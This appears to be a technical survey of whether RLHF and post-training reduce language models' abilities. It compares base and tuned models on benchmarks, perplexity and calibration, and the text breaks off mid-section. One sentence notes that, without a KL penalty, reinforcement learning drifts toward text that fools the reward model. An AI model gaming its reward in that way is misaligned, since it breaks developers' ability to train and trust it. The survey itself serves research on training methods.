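# Whether RLHF lowers performance on structured text: comparisons of base and tuned language models

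## How a text predictor becomes an assistant, and what could be lost

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, they adjust the program to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. The result is a base model. In post-training, they adjust the base model to answer questions and follow instructions. The result is a tuned model, which companies sell as a "chat" or "instruct" model. The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer.

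Training a model to please people may make it worse at predicting text, because the two goals differ. Structured text is an obvious place to look for this loss. Pretraining rewards a model for correctly continuing a column of figures or a list of chess moves, but few people ask an assistant for such continuations.

### Tokens and log loss

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write, the program picks one, appends it and repeats the process. Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* that tokens can hide patterns in single digits from the model, because some models merge the neighbouring digits 8 and 6 into a single token, 86.

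Log loss measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Suppose a model is given "2, 4, 6," and assigns the token 8 a probability of 0.9. If 8 comes next, the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.9, about 0.11. The loss would be 0.51 if the probability were 0.6, and 4.6 if it were 0.01. The model's log loss on a text is the average loss over all its tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this average. A model that assigns probability 1/4 to every token that comes next has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it chose at random among four equally likely tokens.

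The most likely token is 8 whether the model gives it a probability of 0.9 or 0.6. Checking only the model's top answer therefore shows no difference between the two cases, even though the loss on that token is nearly five times as high at 0.6.

### The stages of training

Pretraining minimises log loss over 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, according to Lambert in *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF. Every token counts equally, whatever its quality or later use (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*), so a digit in a table counts as much as a word in a novel.

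The resulting base model continues text. In Lambert's example, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B completed the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, stated that Bush was president and gave the dates of his two terms. The contrast can be starker when the prompt is a question. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter notes that a base model given a question about the capital of France might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

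Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. Developers collect prompts with good written answers and train the model on them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers mask the prompt, so the model learns only from predicting the answer. SFT therefore no longer rewards the model for predicting text that a user might paste in, such as a table or a game record. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts at this stage to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the system that made this sequence of stages standard.

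Fine-tuning a model on a text has a different effect from putting that text in its prompt. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a number series. A model with the list from 1 to 63 in its prompt gives a very high probability to 64. If developers fine-tune it on the list instead, it does not predict 64 straight away, but it does follow the counting pattern once the series continues. The training has changed which texts the model treats as likely without removing its ability to count.

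The next stage turns human judgement into a number. Labellers compare several answers to one prompt; for InstructGPT they ranked between four and nine at a time, and each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a labeller would prefer. Written out, with x for the prompt, A and B for two answers, r for the score and σ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

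> P(labeller prefers A to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Lambert notes that much of the feedback now comes from AI models, so the "human" in RLHF is no longer fully accurate.

Finally comes the reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Left alone, this process would drift towards whatever text happens to fool the reward model, so developers add a charge for moving away from a fixed reference model. The objective is

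> maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, y is an answer that π writes to the prompt x, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers that π itself writes. An answer that π gives eight times as often as π_ref would contributes a term of log 8, about 2.1, each time π writes it. The number β sets how strongly the KL divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for this penalty: it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

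The penalty only partly protects what the base model could do. The reference is normally the SFT model, so the penalty doesn't count changes that SFT has already made. It is also averaged over the training prompts, so it directly measures changes on number series only if those prompts include number series. Among the InstructGPT prompts that Ouyang and colleagues classified, 45.6% asked for free generation of text and 1.9% for the extraction of information.

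Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which optimises the same objective as RLHF without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. DPO uses the exact solution of that objective to derive a simple classification loss, then trains the model on preference pairs with that loss.

The formula above may describe little of how a model is tuned in 2026. Many recipes now include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a reward model checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the code. Some recipes also drop the penalty. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that the makers of GLM-5 removed it and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have none.

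### Structured text, and what a model can do with it

Structured text follows strict rules of form or a repeated pattern. Examples include number series, move lists, tables, code, JSON data, and rows of input-output examples. A model can face at least three tasks with such text, and tuning may affect each differently.

One ability that could be lost is continuing a pattern. Mirchandani and colleagues give an example in which each row holds three digits followed by an answer, such as "5 3 0, 3 5" and "7 6 1, 6 7". The last row stops after "4 8 5", and the right continuation is "8 4", because the rule is to swap the first two digits and drop the third. The model gets no instructions and has to pick up the rule from the examples, which is known as in-context learning. They also tested models on 800 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, which show coloured grids before and after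 a transformation, by writing the grids as digits. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 solved 85. When they replaced the digits with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, it still solved about 44, so a good part of the skill does not depend on what the symbols usually mean.

Another task is to give one correct answer about structured input, such as naming the month with the highest sales in a table. Any wording of the answer is acceptable, and a tuned model may well benefit from first working through the table in several sentences.

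The remaining task, producing a format the user has requested, is different from getting the content right, as *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers work for JigsawStack, which has its own model in the ranking. Each of the 21 models extracted facts from a document and returned them as JSON with prescribed fields. Across all sources, GPT-5.4 met the format 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values exactly right. The scoring is strict, with no credit for "United States" where the key has "American", so some of the gap comes from wording. Still, these models would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only valid JSON.

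The manner of asking matters too. Take the next value of a short series. For a base model, the tester supplies raw text and stops after the last comma:

> 3, 6, 9, 12,

The model should now give 15 a high probability, and the tester can read that probability off directly. For a tuned model, the usual version is a chat message:

> What is the next number in the series 3, 6, 9, 12?

The software puts one marker before this question to open the user's turn, another after it to close the turn, and then a third to open the assistant's turn. The model writes from there, and may well begin with "The next number is". A tester who measures the probability of 15 at the start of the reply would then find it tiny and record a failure, even though the model is about to give the right answer.

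There is also no neutral format for comparing the two models. All of the tuned model's later training used chat markers, so raw text doesn't match that training, but the markers are unfamiliar to many base models. In the RLHF Book's training exercise, a small base model given chat-formatted prompts rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed markers of its own.

### The alignment tax

In 2021, Askell and colleagues described a general worry that making a model helpful and harmless might impose a "tax", leaving it weaker than the raw model. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for their tuned models' lower scores on certain public tests. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the pretrained model's score on a suite of general tests minus the same model's score after safety training.

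By that definition, the tax can be negative. Askell and colleagues titled their discussion "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", and they found both. They tested a mild intervention without RLHF, placing a prompt of fourteen exemplary conversations before Python exercises. Small models did worse with the prompt, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. The size of the tax also depends on which tasks are tested. Large gains on instruction following can hide a loss on number series in the average, so a low overall tax does not rule out a loss on structured text.

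### Three claims that a lower score could support

When a tuned model scores below its base model, the strongest interpretation is that it can no longer do the task, however it is prompted. To support this interpretation, a tester has to try other prompts, worked examples and raw text, and find that they all fail.

A weaker reading is that the ability remains but has become harder to bring out. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six base models and their tuned versions represent internally with what they answer. It measured internal representations with probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity. Probes distinguished German texts by humans from those by AI models well. The models' own answers did not, and tuning lowered the sensitivity of those answers further, by an average of 0.34 on the d′ scale, where 0 means no discrimination.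 Tuning had the opposite effect on judgements of whether negated statements were true. Probes identified the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and tuning repaired their answers. Neither task involves structured text, but there too a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model has lost the information.

The third possibility is that tuning has changed the probabilities but not the top answer, as in the earlier example where 8 had a probability of 0.9 in one case and 0.6 in the other. This doesn't matter to someone who wants only the next number, but it does harm someone who needs a forecast with accurate probabilities, or random samples.

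In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored base and tuned models by log loss on the choices people made in hundreds of psychological experiments. The base models nearly always predicted these choices better, though by a small margin (an average effect size of 0.11 for instruction tuning). Tuning could have caused this merely by concentrating probability on the top answer, but they reasoned that the top answer would then match the human choice at least as often as before. It matched less often, so they ruled out concentration as the sole cause. A model that predicts human choices less well may still be reasoning better, because those choices are not necessarily correct.

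### What a comparison of base and tuned models can establish

The natural way to test this is to compare a base model with the tuned model made from it, because the two share their architecture, size and pretraining data. In the grid puzzles of Mirchandani and colleagues, text-davinci-003, from the InstructGPT series, solved 85 and Google's PaLM solved 42. That gap doesn't show what effect tuning had, because the two models also differ in nearly everything else.

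Comparing a base model with its tuned version measures the effect of post-training as a whole. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models that they post-trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A tester who has only the first and last model cannot tell which of these steps caused a drop in performance, and none of them is RLHF in the classic form, with a separate reward model and PPO. Most published claims that "RLHF" lowered a score rest on comparisons of this sort, so strictly they are claims about post-training.

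A base model may already have had some training towards being an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into a late phase of Olmo 3's pretraining, so comparing its base and tuned versions won't measure the full change. Sometimes no such comparison is possible, and they note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model.

Developers could make the effects of each training stage easier to separate by saving and publishing the model after every stage. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) attributes slow progress in understanding what each stage does to the scarcity of such releases, and names the OLMo models as a notable exception. Intermediate versions can show that a change usually attributed to RLHF happened earlier. Laubrock had them for two models, and in both the change in the authorship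 judgements occurred during SFT, before preference training began.

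## Developers' own tests before and after tuning

The earliest figures for an alignment tax came from the companies that trained the models. OpenAI and Anthropic each published comparisons in 2022 that appear to disagree. OpenAI found clear losses, while Anthropic found gains in its larger models. These models are now obsolete, but the results still matter because they are unusually detailed and show how much the measured effect depends on the choice of test.

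### InstructGPT's losses

Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and their tuned models on public tests, and named four on which RLHF had lowered the scores. In SQuADv2, the model reads a paragraph and answers a question about it, or replies "Not in background" if the paragraph doesn't contain the answer. DROP questions are also about a paragraph, but answering them takes some counting, comparing or arithmetic. In one example, the paragraph gives the percentage of a city's residents in each of five age groups, and the model has to say which group is the second largest, so DROP is the closest of the four to structured text. The other two are translation from French to English and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible of four continuations of a short description.

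The scores below are for the largest models, with 175 billion parameters. The SFT model had only supervised fine-tuning, the PPO model had RLHF, and the PPO-ptx model had RLHF with ordinary pretraining text mixed in. Zero-shot prompts contain no worked examples, while few-shot prompts contain four for SQuADv2 and DROP and fifteen for the other two tests. F1 measures how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer, and BLEU similarly compares a translation with a human one.

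| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, zero-shot (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, zero-shot (accuracy) | 0.781 | 0.753 | 0.743 | 0.807 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
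| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, few-shot (accuracy) | 0.791 | 0.741 | 0.759 | 0.820 |

The PPO model did worse than GPT-3 on every row, and its zero-shot SQuADv2 score fell by about a third. But its zero-shot accuracy at judging whether one statement follows from another rose from 0.563 to 0.704, and its share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 0.284 to 0.755.

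The two DROP rows are the most informative. Without examples, the SFT model scored 15.8 against GPT-3's 27.5. With four examples in the prompt, it scored 35.9 against 35.3, so tuning had not removed the ability. The examples probably showed the model the answer format. Where the expected answer is "25 to 44", a model tuned to write helpful replies may well produce a full sentence, which lowers its F1 score even if the sentence is right.

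The PPO model recovered only partly when given examples, with its deficit on DROP falling from 14.4 points to 7.5. Reinforcement learning may have weakened the model's reading or arithmetic, or made it less likely to follow the examples' format. Either could produce the same score, so the cause is unclear.

SFT can change more than the form of the answer, though the DROP results alone might suggest otherwise. In translation, the SFT model trailed GPT-3 by 2.0 points without examples and by 4.9 with them. HellaSwag is stronger evidence, because the model doesn't write anything in that test. The researchers compared the probabilities that it gave to four continuations, so a chatty style cannot have lowered its score. Tuning changed those probabilities enough to change which continuation ranked first, and the score fell from 0.781 to 0.743. With more than 10,000 questions, that fall is far too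 large to be chance.

The PPO models started from a different SFT model than the one listed beside them, so subtracting one column from the next doesn't give the effect of reinforcement learning. The listed model made 16 passes over the labellers' demonstrations, while the PPO models' starting point made two, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. That starting point was probably closer to GPT-3, so if anything the subtraction understates how much reinforcement learning lowered performance.

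The training stage that lowered scores varied with model size. At 6 billion parameters, zero-shot SQuADv2 fell from 58.7 to 46.5 with SFT alone, and RLHF added nothing to that loss, since the PPO model scored 47.4. At 175 billion parameters, most of the loss appeared only in the PPO model. On QuAC, another reading test, SFT raised the larger model's zero-shot score from 42.6 to 45.2, while the PPO model scored 34.5.

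### Why pretraining text helped and a larger penalty did not

Ouyang and colleagues' remedy was to keep training on ordinary text during the reinforcement learning. The objective for PPO-ptx adds one term to the usual one:

> maximise E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first part is the RLHF objective from the previous section, with the initial SFT model as the reference. In the new part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and log π(z) is the log probability the model assigns to it. Maximising this part amounts to continued pretraining.

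In each round, PPO uses the scored answers to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The program then takes eight pretraining examples for every answer and computes a second gradient, which would improve the model's predictions of those texts. It multiplies the second gradient by γ, which the researchers set to 27.8, adds it to the first and uses the sum to adjust the weights. The second gradient works against changes that raise the reward but make the model much worse at predicting web pages.

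The mixture reversed most of the losses. The PPO-ptx model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and matched it on few-shot SQuADv2, but remained a few points behind in translation. Its zero-shot DROP score barely changed, at 15.2, but with examples it scored 33.3, close to GPT-3. Like the SFT model, it thus seems to fall short on DROP mostly because it doesn't give the expected kind of answer without examples. Labellers liked the PPO-ptx model's answers about as much as the plain PPO model's.

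The KL penalty is meant to keep the model near its starting point, so an alternative is to raise its strength, β. The researchers tried this on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the pretraining term switched off and GPT-3 itself as the reference. They raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times the default, but scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply.

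The two terms probably differ in effect because they cover different texts. The penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, which are what RLHF is supposed to change, so strengthening it cancels the training before it protects other abilities. The pretraining term covers a vast range of other text, which conflicts little with what labellers want. Ouyang and colleagues likewise concluded that the pretraining data itself was critical to fixing the regressions.

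Mixing in pretraining examples seems to slow the decline rather than stop it. When the researchers trained the smallest model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. With four pretraining examples per answer instead of eight, log loss on pretraining text often rose during training. The training experiments below cover later remedies, such as averaging the weights of the models before and after tuning.

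### Anthropic's taxes and bonuses

Askell and colleagues, whose assistant-style prompt hurt small models and helped large ones on Python exercises, also tried that prompt on LAMBADA, which measures plain text continuation by having models predict the last word of a passage. The prompt lowered scores slightly, and the drop did not shrink as the models grew. Context distillation, which trains a model to behave as though the prompt were always there, had a similar effect. However, changes in LAMBADA's formatting moved the scores far more than the prompt did, so a small drop on such a test is weak evidence of lost ability.

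The same laboratory then tested RLHF itself on models of up to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used no human-written demonstrations and mixed in no pretraining text, so InstructGPT's results suggested that their models would lose accuracy. They averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. Small models became much less accurate after RLHF, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on zero-shot tests and stayed level on few-shot tests. The researchers answered "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises the abilities of large models.

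The difference between zero-shot and few-shot results suggests that the gains came from training models to infer what the tester wants when the prompt contains no examples. When examples make the task clear to both models, the tuned one has no advantage. On this reading, RLHF made the large models easier to use without adding to their abilities or taking much away.

Anthropic's results still conflict with OpenAI's few-shot losses. Only one of OpenAI's four tests, HellaSwag, is among Anthropic's seven, and several of the other six are multiple-choice. OpenAI's steepest losses came on tests where the model wrote an answer and a formula compared it with the reference. Anthropic's one exception among the larger models, TriviaQA, also requires written answers. Test format may explain part of the conflict, but LAMBADA also demands an exact word, and the larger models improved on it. Model size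 may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues point out that they collected their feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models had to learn from text unlike their own.

Anthropic also found a gain on code. The researchers took models that had already had extra training on Python and gave them ordinary RLHF, with almost no code in it. On HumanEval, where a model completes a Python function and a program tests the result, small models got worse and large ones got better. For the largest model, the researchers also counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts passed, with k from 1 to 100, and picked the best of ten sampling settings for each version. RLHF raised the score at every k. The gain was modest, and putting a few code examples in the base model's prompt worked slightly better. With buggy code in the prompt, RLHF brought no improvement.

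Bai and colleagues also warn that RLHF narrows a model's range of outputs, so a tuned model may rarely write any of the answers that a rigidly formatted test permits. In a test of gender bias that used sentences such as "The CEO was a", the tuned models were more than ten times less likely than the base models to continue with a gendered word. Comparing the tiny probabilities of "father" and "mother" would have measured mostly noise. Rewording the sentences so that gendered words came naturally gave usable results, and the tuned models' biases closely tracked those of the base models. A test that requires a list of bare numbers could have the same problem.

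### GPT-4 on exams

The standard evidence that RLHF does not change a model's ability comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after tuning. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. The set-up was fair to the base model, because the prompt contained example questions with answers and explanations, and each model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI left essays and other written answers out of this comparison because its method for those probably favoured a model trained to follow instructions.

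The average conceals movement in both directions. Scores fell on 15 exams and rose on 13.

| Exam | Questions | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| GRE Quantitative | 40 | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
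| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |

After tuning, the score fell by three questions on SAT Math and rose by four on GRE Quantitative. These changes go in opposite directions and could be mostly chance, so the SAT result does not establish a loss of mathematical skill. The comparison can rule out a large general loss but cannot detect a moderate loss in one subject, except perhaps on the medical exam, which is by far the longest and where the score fell by about 34 questions. None of these exams tests whether a model can continue a pattern. OpenAI did find a clear loss of calibration, which the next section covers.

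### GPT-4 on medical questions

A second comparison makes the fall on the medical exam look less like chance. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model with the publicly released model on official practice material for the United States medical licensing exam and on several public sets of medical questions. The researchers had access to the base model through their positions at Microsoft and OpenAI. They reported that the base model scored 3 to 5 points higher. It led on nearly every set. One of the few exceptions was professional medicine, where the released model scored 93.8% and the base model 92.7% with five examples in the prompt.

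Their method differed from OpenAI's. The researchers ended the prompt just before the answer and forced the model to reply with a single letter. For the release model, they adapted this prompt into a simulated conversation. Such a format should suit a base model, and the effect of examples suggests that it did. On the licensing material, the base model's average lead fell from about 4 points without examples to about 1.5 points with five, so much of the zero-shot gap came from how the answer was elicited.

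On MedQA, a larger collection of exam questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan, the base model still led the tuned model by 3 to 5 points when both had five examples. Lack of room to reason probably did not cause the gap, because Nori and colleagues found that asking GPT-4 to think step by step did not help on the licensing questions. Also, in OpenAI's own comparison, the tuned model lost 3.2 points on medical questions even though it wrote explanations. Tuning most likely lowered GPT-4's medical accuracy by a few points while its average over all subjects stayed the same. Neither paper explains why medical accuracy would fall.

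### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Post-training has since expanded well beyond RLHF, and technical reports tend to score base and tuned models on different tests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a family of fully open models from Switzerland, uses enough of the same tests for both to allow a comparison. The Apertus developers also ran the competing models themselves, so the report gives base and tuned scores for five families of similar size. In the table below, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and MBPP contains short Python tasks. BBH contains reasoning puzzles, some of them on structured text such as unclosed brackets or small tables. AGIEval draws on admission and qualification exams. Each cell gives the base score, then the tuned score.

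| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MBPP | BBH | AGIEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 66.2 → 78.5 | 38.5 → 48.8 | 50.6 → 51.8 | 60.2 → 68.5 | 37.2 → 45.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.6 → 83.5 | 33.0 → 52.7 | 50.6 → 57.8 | 63.9 → 58.9 | 35.0 → 37.1 |
| Marin 8B | 60.4 → 81.2 | 30.9 → 41.0 | 39.2 → 41.2 | 55.8 → 60.3 | 37.3 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.0 → 94.8 | 58.4 → 76.0 | 62.2 → 70.2 | 84.4 → 84.1 | 58.0 → 39.0 |
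| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 → 84.0 | 36.1 → 48.4 | 48.6 → 60.2 | 65.2 → 72.0 | 35.5 → 38.0 |

Scores rose after tuning in 21 of these 25 pairs. Two of the four falls were under a point. In the other two, OLMo 3 lost five points on BBH and Qwen3.5 lost 19 on AGIEval. The larger Qwen3.5 model, with 27 billion parameters, also scored lower on AGIEval after tuning, dropping from 62.7 to 38.0.

A measurement error is a more plausible explanation for this result than a real loss of exam-taking ability, because Qwen3.5 improved greatly on MMLU-Pro, which is equally exam-like. The Apertus developers warn that the default settings of test software suit base models and understate the scores of tuned ones, for instance by cutting off an answer before the model reaches its conclusion. The same doubt applies to every cell of the table, since the developers tested the tuned models through a chat template and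 may have used different prompts for the two versions. The table omits HumanEval because the tuned scores count a single attempt per problem, and the base scores look too high to have been measured the same way.

Still, these models don't show the broad losses of the early PPO models. They also had much additional training, which could hide harm from RLHF. The reinforcement learning stage for Apertus 1.5 used about 349,000 prompts, including mathematics problems with checked answers and 27,000 tasks on tables. Training on arithmetic should improve arithmetic, and that gain could easily outweigh a loss from preference training.

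The Apertus developers measured the effect of preference training separately. They applied DPO after reinforcement learning, with another AI model as the judge, and the average over their development tests rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model. Mathematics scores rose by more than four points in both models, and reasoning scores by more than two. The 8B model's scores on knowledge tests rose by 13 points. It trained only on its own answers at this stage, so it is very unlikely to have learned that many new facts. More likely, it learned to state what it already knew in a form that the tests could score, the reverse of what happened to InstructGPT on DROP.

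*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives an average of 71.6 over twelve tests after SFT and 73.2 for the finished reasoning model, so the later stages did not lower the average. The report gives no base model scores on these tests, so it does not show whether SFT lowered the average.

Some drops that look like an alignment tax have nothing to do with human preferences. The last stage in the Apertus recipe trains the model to follow a charter of values. This stage seemed to lower the 70B model's performance in mathematics, and the developers left it out of the release. They later traced the drop to a mismatch between this stage and the previous one in the settings of the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. After they fixed the mismatch, the stage left most abilities unchanged.

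Scores can also fall during pretraining. Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7B version of Olmo 3 at several points before any post-training. Its mathematics average was 23.5 after the main phase, 59.8 after a further phase on selected data, and 54.4 after they extended the length of text it could handle. Whether tuning appears to raise or lower a score can therefore depend on which of these versions a tester uses as the base model.

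### What developers choose to test

Developers use the tests they publish to guide their work, which inflates their reported results. The size of this effect is usually unknown, but the Apertus developers measured it by keeping a second set of tests that they never consulted when selecting models. During post-training, the 8B model gained 7.7 points on the tests that guided development and 3.5 on the second set. The 70B model gained 9.0 and 3.2. Both models really did improve, but by less than half as much on the tests that hadn't guided development.

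Averages can hide gains in some abilities and losses in others, as they did for GPT-4. In another Apertus experiment, the developers added written-out reasoning to the SFT data, and the average over 16 text tests barely changed. With reasoning switched on, however, the addition raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points and lowered scores on two tests of following instructions by 12 to 14 points. Those scores fell mainly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning became repetitive and never reached an answer.

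The larger problem is that some tests were never run on both versions. The main tables for Apertus 1.5 give SQuADv2, HellaSwag and LAMBADA for base models only, and DROP for tuned models only. The early papers reported losses on these tests, so the new figures don't show whether those losses persist. Developers split the tests this way because they regard continuing text as a base model's job and stop measuring it once the model has become an assistant. None of these comparisons includes number series or lists of moves, the clearest cases of structured text.

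Outsiders can do some of this testing when developers publish intermediate versions of their models. One of the versions Laubrock used is an OLMo 3 model with reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, without SFT. Testers can use it to examine the effects of reinforcement learning separately from those of SFT.

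## Predicting ordinary text and giving accurate probabilities

Developers rarely report how well their tuned models predict ordinary text, but outside researchers have measured it on models whose base and tuned versions are both public. The tuned versions consistently predict text worse, and the probabilities they assign to their answers are usually less accurate too.

### Perplexity before and after tuning

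*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared base models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families with tuned versions of the same models on nine collections of text. Three collections resemble pretraining data (Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers), two contain news and papers released after the models, one contains instructions with answers, and three contain conversations with an assistant.

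Perplexity rose after tuning in all four groups. The tuned models were worse at predicting web pages, as expected, but they were also worse at predicting conversations with assistants, the kind of text that tuning is meant to produce. This is probably because tuning teaches a model to strongly favour its own answers and wording, so it gives a low probability to the different answers in recorded conversations, even good ones.

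*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) reports perplexity per word on about 80 million words of web pages, code, books, papers and encyclopedia articles. Tuning raised it from 9.86 to 13.91 for Llama 2 7B and from 9.80 to 12.76 for OLMo 2 7B. The 13-billion-parameter base models in the same families scored 8.77 and 8.76. Converted to log loss, tuning raised Llama 2 7B's loss by 0.34 nats per word, about three times the 0.12 reduction from nearly doubling the size of the base model.

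Tuning seems to worsen prediction more in newer models. Yuan, Shao and Li's *Information Capacity* (2025) measured how well models compress text. This amounts to measuring log loss in bits, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model predicts it better. On a mixture of books, web pages, code and papers, the base version of Seed-OSS 36B needs 2.61 bits per token. The tuned version needs about 3.20, calculated from its score, so perplexity per token rose from roughly 6.1 to 9.2.

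The same model family also includes a base model pretrained without any instruction data. The two base models differ by only about 0.002 bits per token, so instruction data does almost no harm when a model sees it alongside plenty of plain text. This fits Ouyang and colleagues' success with mixing pretraining text into RLHF. Yuan and colleagues attribute the larger losses in models such as Qwen3 to recent reinforcement learning methods. However, they compared models only before and after all of post-training, so SFT could have caused some of those losses.

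Results for structured text are mixed. Tjuatja and Neubig used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to group words by their context and by the probabilities that the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B gave them. Of the 26 groups on which the models clearly differed, the tuned model did better on 17, including markup and web content, narrative style and common grammatical constructions. The base model did better on source attributions, metadata and the formatting of archival records.

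A model can do better than another on most of these groups and still have a much higher perplexity. Counting groups ignores how often each kind of word occurs, and log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Raising the probability of the right word from 0.6 to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.41, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the loss by 4.6.

### Whether further training closes the gap

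Higher perplexity might mean only that a tuned model starts out assigning too much probability to chat-style text and is slow to adjust to other text. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned both the base and the tuned models on the training portion of each collection, then measured perplexity again. If this were the only difference, fine-tuning on Wikipedia should have lowered the tuned model's perplexity there to the base model's level. The tuned models still had higher perplexity than the base models, even on the instruction and chat collections.

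This is good evidence that the change goes deeper than style, but weaker evidence that the model has lost the ability. The tuned model starts the extra training further from the goal, so it might be behind when training stops but catch up with more training. Training both models until neither improved would settle this, as would several runs of each, which the researchers lacked the resources to do. They conclude only that recovering the lost skill is not trivial. Even a full recovery would not have shown that the tuned model had kept the skill, since it might have learned it again.

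The researchers also used the Shannon game to check whether tuning had distorted the probabilities but left their order intact. The score in this game is the number of wrong tokens the model ranks above the right one, regardless of their exact probabilities. They played it on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word.

| Llama 2 | Right word ranked first | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
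| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.62 |
| 7B, tuned | 56.7% | 9.99 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.18 |
| 70B, tuned | 66.5% | 8.64 |

The small model lost a good deal of accuracy. The 70B model ranked the right word first almost as often as before, but when it missed, it tended to rank the right word lower. A few passages where the right word ranks very low can heavily affect this kind of average, so the 70B result is less clear than it appears. It also seems to conflict with Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF improved the LAMBADA scores of Anthropic's larger models. But the models and prompts differed, and Anthropic's earlier work had shown how much formatting alone can change scores on this test.

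### Where the probability goes

Part of the rise in log loss could come from tuned models giving their top choice too much probability. Adjusting a setting called temperature shows how much this can raise the loss. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier without changing their order. When Yuan and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 for the base version of Qwen3 8B, the loss rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token. That increase is about half the rise seen in Seed-OSS after tuning.

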